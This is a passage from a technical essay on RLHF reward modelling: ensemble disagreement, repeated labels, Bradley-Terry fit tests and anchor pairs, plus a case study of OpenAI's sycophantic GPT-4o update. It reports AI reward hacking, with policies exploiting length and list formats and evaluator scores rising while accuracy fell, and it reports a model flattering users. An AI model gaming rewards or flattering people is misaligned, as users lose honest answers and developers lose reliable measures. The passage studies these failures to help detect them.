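where r_max is the highest score the model allows and λ is the KL penalty. The policy keeps comparing the two bad answers with each other, and these labels never correct the mistake. With r_max = 1 and λ = 0.1, the probability is less than 1 in 22,000. Li and Yan's theorem gives at least a 16% chance that the policy is still far from the best one after 11,000 comparisons. Halving λ raises that number to about 240 million.

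Two similar methods in effect take one answer from the current policy and the other from the starting policy, which creates a different problem. If the starting policy nearly always gives a terrible answer, the current policy's answer nearly always wins, and the labels cannot show which of several decent answers is best.

Li and Yan solve this by comparing an answer from the latest policy with one from the previous policy, and by measuring optimism relative to the latest policy. After T comparisons, the total loss grows roughly as T^((λ+1)/(λ+2)), which is T^0.52 at λ = 0.1, and no longer depends exponentially on r_max/λ. Meta's practice of pairing answers from different versions of Llama 2 is loosely similar.

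The proof covers a fixed list of answers with no prompts, and each answer has its own score, so misfit cannot occur. The bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of possible answers, which makes it useless as a numerical guarantee for text. The two counterexamples matter more in practice because they show that an exploration bonus is wasted if the labelled pairs do not measure the uncertain difference.

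Tests of optimism on language models have given mixed results. Singhal and colleagues adapted COPO, a method that adds a bonus for rarely seen answers. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 38.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.5% for ordinary online DPO, but it did better than ordinary DPO with the smallest model.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Disagreement can reveal an error only if some members of the ensemble don't make it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this implies. Suppose that each of J reward models has an error c + u on an answer, where c is common to all of them and u is its own independent error. Then

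variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = (1 − 1/J)·Var(u)

The common error is missing from the second line. It can be large even when the reward models agree almost perfectly, and adding more models doesn't reduce it. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect it. If the true quality of some answers were 1 point lower and every reward model's error on them 1 point higher, all the scores would be the same. Detecting the common error requires outside evidence, such as new human labels or a test with known answers.

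When Afrin and Shihab measured errors relative to a separate reward model, a panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. If their errors had the same average correlation, 100 judges would be equivalent to about 1.8. The study may overstate that correlation, because noise in the reference model looks like an error that all the judges share.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already seen such errors during training. They built ensembles of five reward models and optimised policies against them. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After optimisation against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, and the same happened with three of the five reward models used alone. On a summarisation task, the policy optimised against the ensemble doubled the length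 of its summaries.

The ensembles still helped. When Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a single model had an average win rate of 85.3%. Five models that shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, and five pretrained separately reached 90%. DeepMind's 100 heads share a whole network, so they resemble the less diverse ensemble with shared pretraining. Their random parts add variety, but if the shared network represents two answers identically, each head scores them equally and the method will not choose that pair. Eisenstein and colleagues warned that this kind of ensemble might miss the same errors as theirs.

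They also found more overoptimisation when the evaluator was a language model that had not seen the preference data than when it was a reward model trained on that data. DeepMind's simulator provided the labels for its reward models, so an outside judge might also score DeepMind's policies lower.

Later work has not removed the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models from different training runs can reduce overoptimisation, but averaging would not remove an error common to all the runs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators first improved at school mathematics problems. With longer training, its accuracy fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising.

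Earlier evidence also counts against using ensembles to choose what to label. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which this method did no better than random selection, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models were too alike because they came from the same pretrained model. The results from DeepMind and from Singhal and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble has since become a useful guide to where it can learn quickly, which is not necessarily where it is wrong.

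### Keeping some labels random

DeepMind's method explores only among answers that the current policy gives. Each batch contains 1,024 answers, so a kind of answer that the policy gives once in 1,000 tries appears about once per batch. Answers that the policy no longer gives have to come from an older policy or deliberate edits.

Singhal and colleagues' method also risks training the policy on errors that all the reward models share. About half of the prompts, those on which the ensemble agrees, never go to the judge, and the policy learns from the ensemble's own labels there. Singhal and colleagues keep these labels out of the ensemble's training so that it doesn't reinforce its own errors, but nothing checks whether the labels are correct. If all the reward models overrate lists, the prompts on which they unanimously prefer a list are the least likely to get an outside label.

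The case for choosing pairs by disagreement is strongest when people supply the labels and a separate reward model learns from them. Generating sixteen answers then costs much less than labelling, and there is reasonably good evidence of a saving, though not of its size. With DPO and a cheap automated judge, random pairs from the current policy are a sensible default, and a more complicated rule is worth using only if it performs better.

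Labels on randomly chosen pairs, which guard against misfit in an optimal design, can also reveal errors that the reward models share, as long as they include pairs on which the ensemble agrees. Suppose every reward model gives one answer a 90% chance of winning in each of 400 such pairs. If the models are right, about 40 labels should favor the other answer, with a standard deviation of 6. If 60 do, the models almost certainly share an error, and sorting those 60 pairs by length or format may show what it is.

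## Labelling the same pair more than once

Labels on randomly chosen pairs show how often a reward model is wrong overall, but one label cannot show whether it is wrong about a particular pair. Suppose the model gives answer A a 90% chance of beating answer B, and the only labeller who sees the pair picks B. That would happen 10% of the time if the model is right, and 60% of the time if A's true chance is 40%. More labels on the same pair are needed to tell whether the model is wrong or the first label was just an unlikely result.

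Most preference datasets don't have more than one label for each pair. In the standard format that Liu and colleagues describe, each record has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

### What single labels can show

Even with one label per pair, a developer can check the model's predictions across a group of pairs. A *calibration check* compares the predicted number of wins with the actual number, as in the earlier example of 400 pairs with a 90% prediction. It doesn't require repeats, because the noise in a yes-or-no label depends only on the true probability p.

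But errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group. Suppose the reward model predicts 70% for each of 400 pairs, but the true probability is 95% for half of them and 45% for the rest. The true average is also 70%, so the check finds no error, although the model is wrong by 25 points on every pair. Splitting the pairs by length or topic would expose the error only if the developer happened to choose a property that distinguishes the two halves.

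A second label on each pair would expose it without any such guess. Two independent labellers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If every pair had a true probability of 70%, about 168 of the 400 pairs would get conflicting labels. In the mixed case, about 118 would, which is five standard deviations fewer. The developer can also calculate the size of the misfit. Write y for a label (1 or 0) and p̂ for the model's prediction. On pairs that the model has not trained on,

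average (y − p̂)² = average p(1 − p) + average (p̂ − p)²

The left side is the total prediction error. The first term on the right is the pure error, which equals half the disagreement rate, and the last term is the misfit. In the example, the total is 0.21 and the pure error is 0.1475. That leaves a misfit of 0.0625, the square of 25 percentage points. With one label per pair, the developer knows only the total.

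*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits rewards to the share of labellers who prefer each answer, and for the same reason it uses only datasets with at least two judgments of every answer.

### Disagreement in MultiPref

MultiPref is a public dataset with four labels on each of 10,461 pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the labels come from 227 people, and each pair has two labels from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject. About 26% of the labels are ties.

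*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the individual labels in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, which has three to five labellers per pair. Labellers preferred opposite answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

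Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why people disagreed. These were the most common causes, and a pair could have several:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
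| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than careless labelling. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the people classifying the pairs agreed only moderately about the causes (κ of about 0.6). Still, policies also learn to exploit length and format, so optimisation may have the strongest effect where labellers are most divided.

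Reward models mostly failed to capture disagreement among labellers. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry reward models predicted about as large a reward gap between the two answers when labellers were divided as when they agreed. On MultiPref pairs that most labellers had called a tie, a model trained on majority votes gave the answer it scored higher a 66% chance of being preferred, on average. Training on every individual label lowered that to 58%.

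Majority voting exaggerates preferences. If 70% of labellers prefer A, the true score gap is 0.85. But a majority of three labellers prefers A 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%, so a reward model trained on majority votes learns a gap of 1.29 or 1.64. This has the same effect on the policy as cutting the KL penalty by about a third or a half. Developers who pay for several labels per pair can avoid this by training on every individual label instead of the majority vote.

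Filtering can also make labellers look more consistent than they are. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five labels per pair, kept only the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. After this filtering, they report a κ of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs. With two options and five labellers, at least three labels always match, so this rule would produce perfect agreement even if everyone chose at random. HelpSteer3's six-step scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Similarly, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a κ of 0.71 for its filtered helpfulness ratings, while Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.39 for preferences using all the labels. Filtering may improve a training set, but a developer who estimates pure error from the remaining labels will underestimate it and mistake noise for misfit.

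### Testing the Bradley-Terry model on three answers

The Bradley-Terry model can match any probability for a single pair, because some score gap always produces it. The model can be tested only when labellers compare three or more answers to the same prompt in a closed loop, such as A with B, B with C, and A with C. The score gap between A and C must then equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

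Suppose 50 labellers judge each of the three pairs. A beats B 35 times, and B beats C 35 times. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, so the model predicts log-odds of 1.69 for A against C, or 84.5%. If A actually beats C only 30 times, or 60%, the log-odds are 0.41, and the model's prediction is too high by 1.29 in log-odds.

Log-odds estimated from n labels have a variance of about 1/(n·p(1 − p)). The variances of the three estimates add up, so the standard error of the discrepancy is

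√(1/10.5 + 1/10.5 + 1/12) = 0.52

and z = 1.29/0.52, or about 2.5. If the Bradley-Terry model were right, a discrepancy this large in either direction would occur about 1.4% of the time. A developer who ignored it and fitted the model anyway would get these predictions:

| Pair | Labels | Best-fitting Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 60% |
| B beats C | 70% | 60% |
| A beats C | 60% | 70% |

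The model gives A and C the largest score gap, although labellers' preference between them is the weakest. A policy trained on these scores would favour A over C much more strongly than labellers do.

Smaller misfits take more labels to detect this way. If A really beat C 77% of the time, the developer would need about 500 labels on each pair for an 80% chance of a significant result, or 1,500 labels across the three pairs.

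A developer can also test the model by labelling each pair once in many triples of answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two possible cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and the reverse) are equally likely for every triple, whatever the scores. The developer names the answers by a rule fixed in advance, such as A for the longest and C for the shortest, and counts the cycles in each direction. With the probabilities in the example, 100 triples would give about 20 cycles one way and 5 the other. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This test takes 300 labels, twice as many as the repeated labels in the example, but they can cover 100 prompts instead of one. If the misfit runs one way on half the prompts and the other way on the rest, the developer cannot detect it from these counts but could still detect it by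 labelling each pair repeatedly.

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops general tests for many items. The basic statistic sums the squared differences between each pair's average result and its fitted score gap, weighting each pair by how many times it was compared. Singh and Davidov prove that this statistic is always zero when the comparisons contain no closed loop. A dataset with one pair per prompt has no loops, so it cannot be used to test whether score gaps add up within a prompt, however many labels it contains.

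Their theory covers results measured on a continuous scale, such as winning margins. In a simulation with 30 items and ten comparisons per pair, their test detected a misfit 82% of the time, compared with 8% for a standard 1940 test that counts cycles. They also sketch a Bradley-Terry version that worked in preliminary experiments, but they call it not fully satisfactory because it ignores the fact that the data are yes-or-no.

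Singh and Davidov applied the test to nine seasons of results from the NBA, the American basketball league. In every season, the results departed significantly from a model that gives each team a single strength. But the teams responsible for the poor fit kept changing, so those from one season did not reliably predict those from the next. A developer might likewise establish that a reward model's form is wrong without learning which answers to distrust.

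### Intransitive preferences

In the example, A beats C most of the time, so the three answers have a clear order even though the Bradley-Terry model fits badly. A wider class of models gives each answer a fixed score plus random noise, without assuming the Bradley-Terry curve. Under these models, A must beat C at least 70% of the time, a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. The observed 60% is only about one standard error below that. The 150 labels are therefore evidence against the Bradley-Terry curve, but they don't rule out every model with one score per answer.

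A true cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, would rule out every model that gives each answer a single score and predicts that most people prefer the higher-scoring answer. A cycle can arise even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each answer then beats the next by two to one, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores all three equally. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) warns that fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to cyclic data distorts the ranking, and offers a model that estimates the cycles separately.

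Language models used as judges show such inconsistencies too. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models repeatedly compare 50 items in each of four tasks, covering jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, violations of strong transitivity were larger than a single score plus noise could explain, even with the prompt and the order of the options held fixed. In one dilemma, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

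Chawla and colleagues often predicted the choices better with a mixture of several consistent rankings than with a single one. But with so many repeated comparisons, even slight violations become statistically significant. Also, none of the tasks involved comparing answers to a prompt. For some combinations of model and task, one ranking was enough, so an AI judge's consistency on one task is weak evidence of its consistency on another.

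Repeated labels from a mixed crowd cannot reveal which rankings people hold. For example, one crowd might be split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, and another evenly among all six possible rankings of those answers. Every pair would split 50–50 in both crowds. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot identify such types of labeller, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers. Developers who want to know which rankings people hold should have the same people judge all three pairs and record who gave each label.

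A test that finds no significant misfit doesn't establish that preferences are transitive, since it may have had too few labels. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) assumes that transitivity fails unless the labels provide enough evidence against that assumption. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies Bayes factors, which can favour either transitivity or its violation, to language models' repeated choices. But weak transitivity means only that the answers have a consistent order. The 70%, 70% and 60% in the example satisfy it, so even strong evidence for it would not validate a Bradley-Terry reward model.

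### New pairs or more labels per pair

A developer who mainly wants an accurate reward model should usually spend the next label on a new pair. A second label reduces the noise on one pair, while a label on a new pair also brings in another prompt and two more answers. Suppose the developer is estimating an average over all pairs, such as how often people prefer the longer answer, with k labels in total and K on each pair. The variance is

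(s²/k)·[1 + (K − 1)ρ]

where s² is the variance of a single label and ρ is the correlation between two labels on the same pair. When half the pairs have a true probability of 95% and half 45%, ρ is 0.30. A thousand labels spread three to a pair are then only as informative as about 630 labels on separate pairs. A second label would be the better purchase only if obtaining a new pair, before anyone labelled it, cost at least 85% as much as a label. Generating two answers usually costs far less.

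New pairs are worth more than repeats because people's preferences also depend on things that the features leave out. Optimal design often repeats the same few points. This would lose nothing if the reward model were exactly right, because a repeat would then be worth as much as a new pair with the same features.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a related result for evaluation. When the labelling budget is large enough, the best way to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate is to label each item once, with a few unusual exceptions. Taking a majority vote of three labels per item raises the better classifier's expected lead by a factor of at most 1.5, while using the same number of labels on three times as many items improves precision by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. A developer comparing two reward models on held-out pairs faces much the same choice.

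The evidence on training is more mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues in which single labels on more examples worked better for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise. They also cite a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues in which repeated labels worked better for some decision trees when the labels were very noisy. Other work they cite shows that training on separate labels beats majority voting if the model is right, but that majority voting can be more robust if the model is wrong. A developer who expects serious misfit therefore has some reason to compare separate labels with majority voting, despite the exaggerated gaps.

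Adding labellers can help even if each pair gets no more labels. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows that, with a fixed set of labellers, some error remains however many examples each one labels. Its bound on the error is lowest when every label comes from a different person. That is rarely practical and would leave no way to spot a careless labeller.

Some recent studies appear to recommend the opposite. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated labels resembling those in five datasets on topics such as toxicity and chatbot safety. They varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, and measured how reliably a test could tell two models apart. In a summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) write that one to five labels per item are often too few and that reliable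 results often need more than ten. About 1,000 labels in total can be enough if the developer divides them well.

The best division between more items and more labels per item depends on the measure. Pandita and colleagues found that more items generally helped when the measure was agreement with the majority, while more labels per item helped when the measure compared the full spread of opinion. A single label always gives a split of 100% to 0%, so it is poor evidence of whether a predicted split of 70% to 30% is right. But a developer can compare two reward models' predicted probabilities by their average −log P, the quantity that training minimises. The true probabilities give the lowest average even with one label per pair, so this comparison doesn't require repeated labels.

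Later work supports spreading labels over more items. In all 15 comparisons in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer, and 14 of the differences were significant. On one dataset of labelled emotions, the first extra label on an item improved predictions by 0.58 nats and the next by only 0.22. However, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that more labels per item are needed when each labeller's habits are taken into account. On a chatbot-safety dataset, the best number per item rose from 40 to 100 for one measure.

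Repeating labels for diagnosis takes only a small share of the budget. A developer with 10,000 labels could put 9,500 on new pairs and use the other 500 to label 500 of those pairs again. This raises standard errors by less than 3% compared with labelling 10,000 new pairs, and it measures the disagreement rate to within about 2 points. The developer should choose the repeated pairs at random before seeing the first labels. Relabelling only pairs with surprising labels would make labellers look less consistent than they are, because those labels are less likely to be repeated. Testing the Bradley-Terry model would take a separate set of triples, ideally of answers from the latest policy.

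### Errors that repeated labels share

Repeated labels measure how much labellers differ from one another, so they cannot reveal a bias that all the labellers share. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for such biases by comparing MultiPref's two groups of labellers, experts and crowdworkers. On 2,885 pairs, both experts agreed and both crowdworkers agreed, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. A developer who had hired only one group would have seen unanimous labels on these pairs.

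Some of those reversals must be due to chance. If every labeller in both groups had an 80% chance of picking the same answer, and nobody chose a tie, 11% of such pairs would show opposite winners. A fairer test would take all the pairs on which the four labels split two against two. If the groups didn't differ, the experts would be on one side and the crowdworkers on the other in a third of these pairs. A higher share would be evidence of a real difference.

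Win rates also suggest a difference between the groups. Switching groups changed the win rates of the six language models in MultiPref by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the models appear equally often, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, but that is little reassurance about a reward model's training data, because a reward model learns from individual pairs.

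Repeated answers from an AI judge are an even weaker check. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each model the same film comparisons ten times at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, and requires at least 95% consistency. Ten such answers amount to one label, so counting them as ten would make the estimated pure error almost zero and make every difference from the reward model look like misfit. A higher temperature gives more varied answers, but they still share the same judge's biases.

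Small changes in presentation can expose those habits. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, three AI judges reversed their preference on 45%, 25% and 24% of pairs. When only the output format changed, one judge gave the same verdict on 47% of 500 pairs. Of the verdicts that switched winner, 146 moved from answer A to answer B and 3 moved the other way. Asking again in the same format would not have revealed this. Developers should therefore vary the order, the format and the judge, though Afrin and Shihab found that different judges can share errors.

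Labels can also change between rounds because the instructions or the labellers change. In HelpSteer3, labellers from one company mostly judged one answer clearly better, while those from another, who handled the multilingual pairs, more often gave judgments near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their labellers differently, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Since each company labelled different pairs, we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. A developer who changed suppliers between rounds would have the same problem, because the answers being compared would change too.

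### Anchor pairs

A developer can separate a change in the labelling from a change in the answers by having people label a fixed set of *anchor pairs* again in every round, mixed in with new pairs so that the labellers don't know which are which. The answers in the anchor pairs stay the same, so a systematic change in their labels must come from the labellers, their instructions or the conditions of the work.

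Suppose the developer collects one new label on each of 500 anchor pairs every round and tracks how often people prefer the longer answer. With the 95% and 45% pairs from earlier, the change between two rounds has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 7 points. Using different pairs each round would raise the standard error to 2.9 points, because the pairs would also vary.

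An average can hide drift, for example if labellers become fonder of lists on some prompts and less fond of them on others. Two labels per anchor pair in each round would help. If a pair's true probability changes from p₁ to p₂, then

disagreement between rounds − average disagreement within rounds = (p₁ − p₂)²

Averaged over all the anchor pairs, this gives the mean squared change, in which shifts in opposite directions don't cancel.

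Closely matched pairs make the most sensitive anchors. If new instructions add 0.5 to one answer's score, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% in a tied pair but only from 95% to 97% in a one-sided pair. Labels on closely matched pairs are also noisier, but not by enough to cancel this advantage. A few one-sided pairs are still useful for catching careless labelling.

Forensic examiners don't always repeat their own judgments when they see the same evidence again. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) describes an FBI follow-up study in which 72 examiners judged 25 earlier items again. They repeated 90% of their decisions that there was no match and 89% of their decisions that there was one, but only 68% of their inconclusive verdicts. A developer would need a similar baseline for preference labels before treating a changed verdict as drift. Having some labellers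 judge their own earlier pairs again would also help to separate changes in individuals' judgments from changes in who is labelling.

Anchor pairs gradually become less relevant because they contain answers from old policies. If a new policy starts using tables and labellers' opinions of tables change, anchors without tables won't show the change. Developers can add some of the latest policy's pairs to the anchor set each round and keep enough old ones to link the rounds. Even then, anchors show only changes in labelling, so they won't reveal a fault that labellers have rewarded since the first round.

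## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users: what a confirmation run must measure

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. The people rating the model had rewarded this fault, and users in a trial had liked the new version. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

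### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives more detail.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no weights or scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

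Unlike the labels in earlier sections, a thumbs-up records that one user liked one answer, without comparing it with another, and it comes from the person the answer flatters.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the changes could still fail in combination. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 to the flattering answer's score. If the two answers are equally likely at the start and λ is 0.1, the best policy gives the frank answer 99.8% of the time with one change, 88% with two and 12% with all three. An engineer would look for such an interaction with a factorial experiment, which needs eight versions of the model for three changes. But the experiment reveals interactions only in what the engineer measures, and OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy.

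### The decision to launch

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on fixed sets of prompts and has experts talk to the model. It also runs an *A/B test*, in which it gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with other users'. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions in April and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, a candidate called HH internally stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

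The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed, but published accounts differ on how specific its objection was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI chose to rely on the trial over the testers' impressions.

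Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. That version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back to an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

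OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and focus more on users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

### The classical confirmation run

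An experimenter who has found a promising optimum makes fresh runs there and compares their average with a range calculated beforehand. Stat-Ease's *Confirmation*, a help page for experimental design software, describes this range as a *prediction interval* for the average of n_c new runs. For settings x, it is

ŷ(x) ± t · s · √(1/n_c + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x)

where ŷ(x) is the predicted response, s is the estimated noise and t is a multiplier that depends on the confidence level and the amount of data. The first term under the root is the noise in the new runs. The second is the uncertainty in the prediction itself, which new runs do not reduce, so Stat-Ease notes that the interval stops narrowing at some point. An average outside the interval is a failure to confirm.

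NIST's engineer made five new runs at 189.5 °C and 350 minutes, and they averaged a 72.0% yield. The first plane had predicted 74.5%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 101%. Even unlimited new runs would narrow that interval only to 49–100%. Almost any result would have fallen inside it, so the agreement is weak evidence for the plane.

A developer can usually set a stricter test. Suppose a new policy wins 60% of 1,000 comparisons against the old one, and the developer plans another 1,000 on new prompts. If only the sample changes, the second win rate should fall between about 56% and 64%. The developer should write down this range before collecting the labels, because it is easy to justify accepting 54% afterwards.

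### The best of ten checkpoints

During training, developers save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, and often release the one with the highest score. That score tends to overstate how good the checkpoint is, for the same reason that the engineer's best yield along the path was too high.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the developer measures each one's win rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which takes about 1,100 comparisons each. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the winner will look about 2.3 points better than average by chance. With 100 checkpoints, it will look 3.8 points better. A significance test corrects for this only if it accounts for the selection. If each checkpoint has a 2.5% chance of wrongly appearing better than a known baseline, at least one of ten will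 do so 22% of the time.

Fresh comparisons remove this bias, and the developer needs them only for the winner. Selection is still useful when the checkpoints really differ. If the true differences vary as much as the noise, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real, as in Gao and colleagues' example.

OpenAI's procedure had some protection against this error. OpenAI chose the handful of candidates using offline scores and then tested them on real users, so luck in the offline scores could not carry over to the trial. Choosing HH as the best of the handful may still have inflated its trial results a little. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and testing on even a small fraction of them would have made the standard errors tiny. OpenAI has not published the size of the trial, but chance is an unlikely explanation for HH's results, and users probably did prefer it.

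### Why a repeat of the trial would have passed

If users really preferred HH, a second trial with new users would have shown the same preference, with a result within the prediction interval, and OpenAI would have been more confident in the wrong decision.

Selection makes this worse. Suppose each candidate's approval rating is the sum of its quality and its flattery, which vary independently between candidates, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The candidate with the highest approval out of ten will be about 2.2 points above average, half from quality and half from flattery. Fresh ratings will confirm all 2.2 points. If flattery does as much harm as quality does good, the winner is on average no better than a candidate chosen at random.

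Of the three sources of a false optimum, new labels of the old kind can therefore expose two:

| Check on the new policy | Too few labels | Reward model wrong about the new answers | Labels that reward the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward model, same prompts | No | No | No |
| Fresh labels of the same kind, new prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| A different measure that responds to the fault | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

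The condition in the last row matters because OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding and safety measured something other than user approval, and HH still passed them. A model can flatter people without getting worse at mathematics. Benchmarks exposed some of Oh and colleagues' policies, whose win rates rose while their benchmark scores fell, but only because those policies had also lost some ability.

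Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss gradual drift. The March version was already too flattering, so it would have been a poor baseline for testing whether HH flattered more. Suppose each of five updates is slightly more flattering than the one before, and judges pick the newer version as the more flattering in 55% of comparisons. Each step looks small, but if the Bradley-Terry model holds, judges would pick the fifth update over the original 73% of the time. To detect this drift, a developer needs at least one fixed reference, such as an old version or a written standard.

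### Measuring flattery since 2025

Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI was developing one when it released HH. A good test is hard to build because sycophancy takes several forms. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), which cites the GPT-4o rollback, criticises earlier tests for covering only factual questions in a single exchange and introduces a test with longer conversations.

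*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests at different stages of training. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer as the user's objections escalate, the second how often it agrees with the user's opinions, and the third how far it goes to protect the user's self-image. Praise for the cereal café would count in the third test but not in the first, because the question has no correct answer to abandon.

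These forms may also have different causes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 checkpoints from five families of models and found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One of them, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text but appeared in every model with further training. A developer who tests for one form therefore can't assume that the others have changed in the same way.

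Scores also depend on the details of the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy. It also cites the concern that most tests use automated judges that nobody has checked against people's perception of sycophancy.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, using a sycophancy score as a reward signal. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4o scores 0.145 on conversations resembling real use and GPT-5's main model scores 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The A/B results are reassuring about coverage because they come from real conversations, but less so about whether the score measures sycophancy accurately. The card mentions no separate grader for the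 evaluation, and a policy trained to score low may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the grader recognises.

Outside evidence is more independent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and a new test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Neither depends on whether users like the answers.

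A developer can keep a measure independent by not using it to train the model or choose a checkpoint. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. It also warned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Forecasts that production data can contradict

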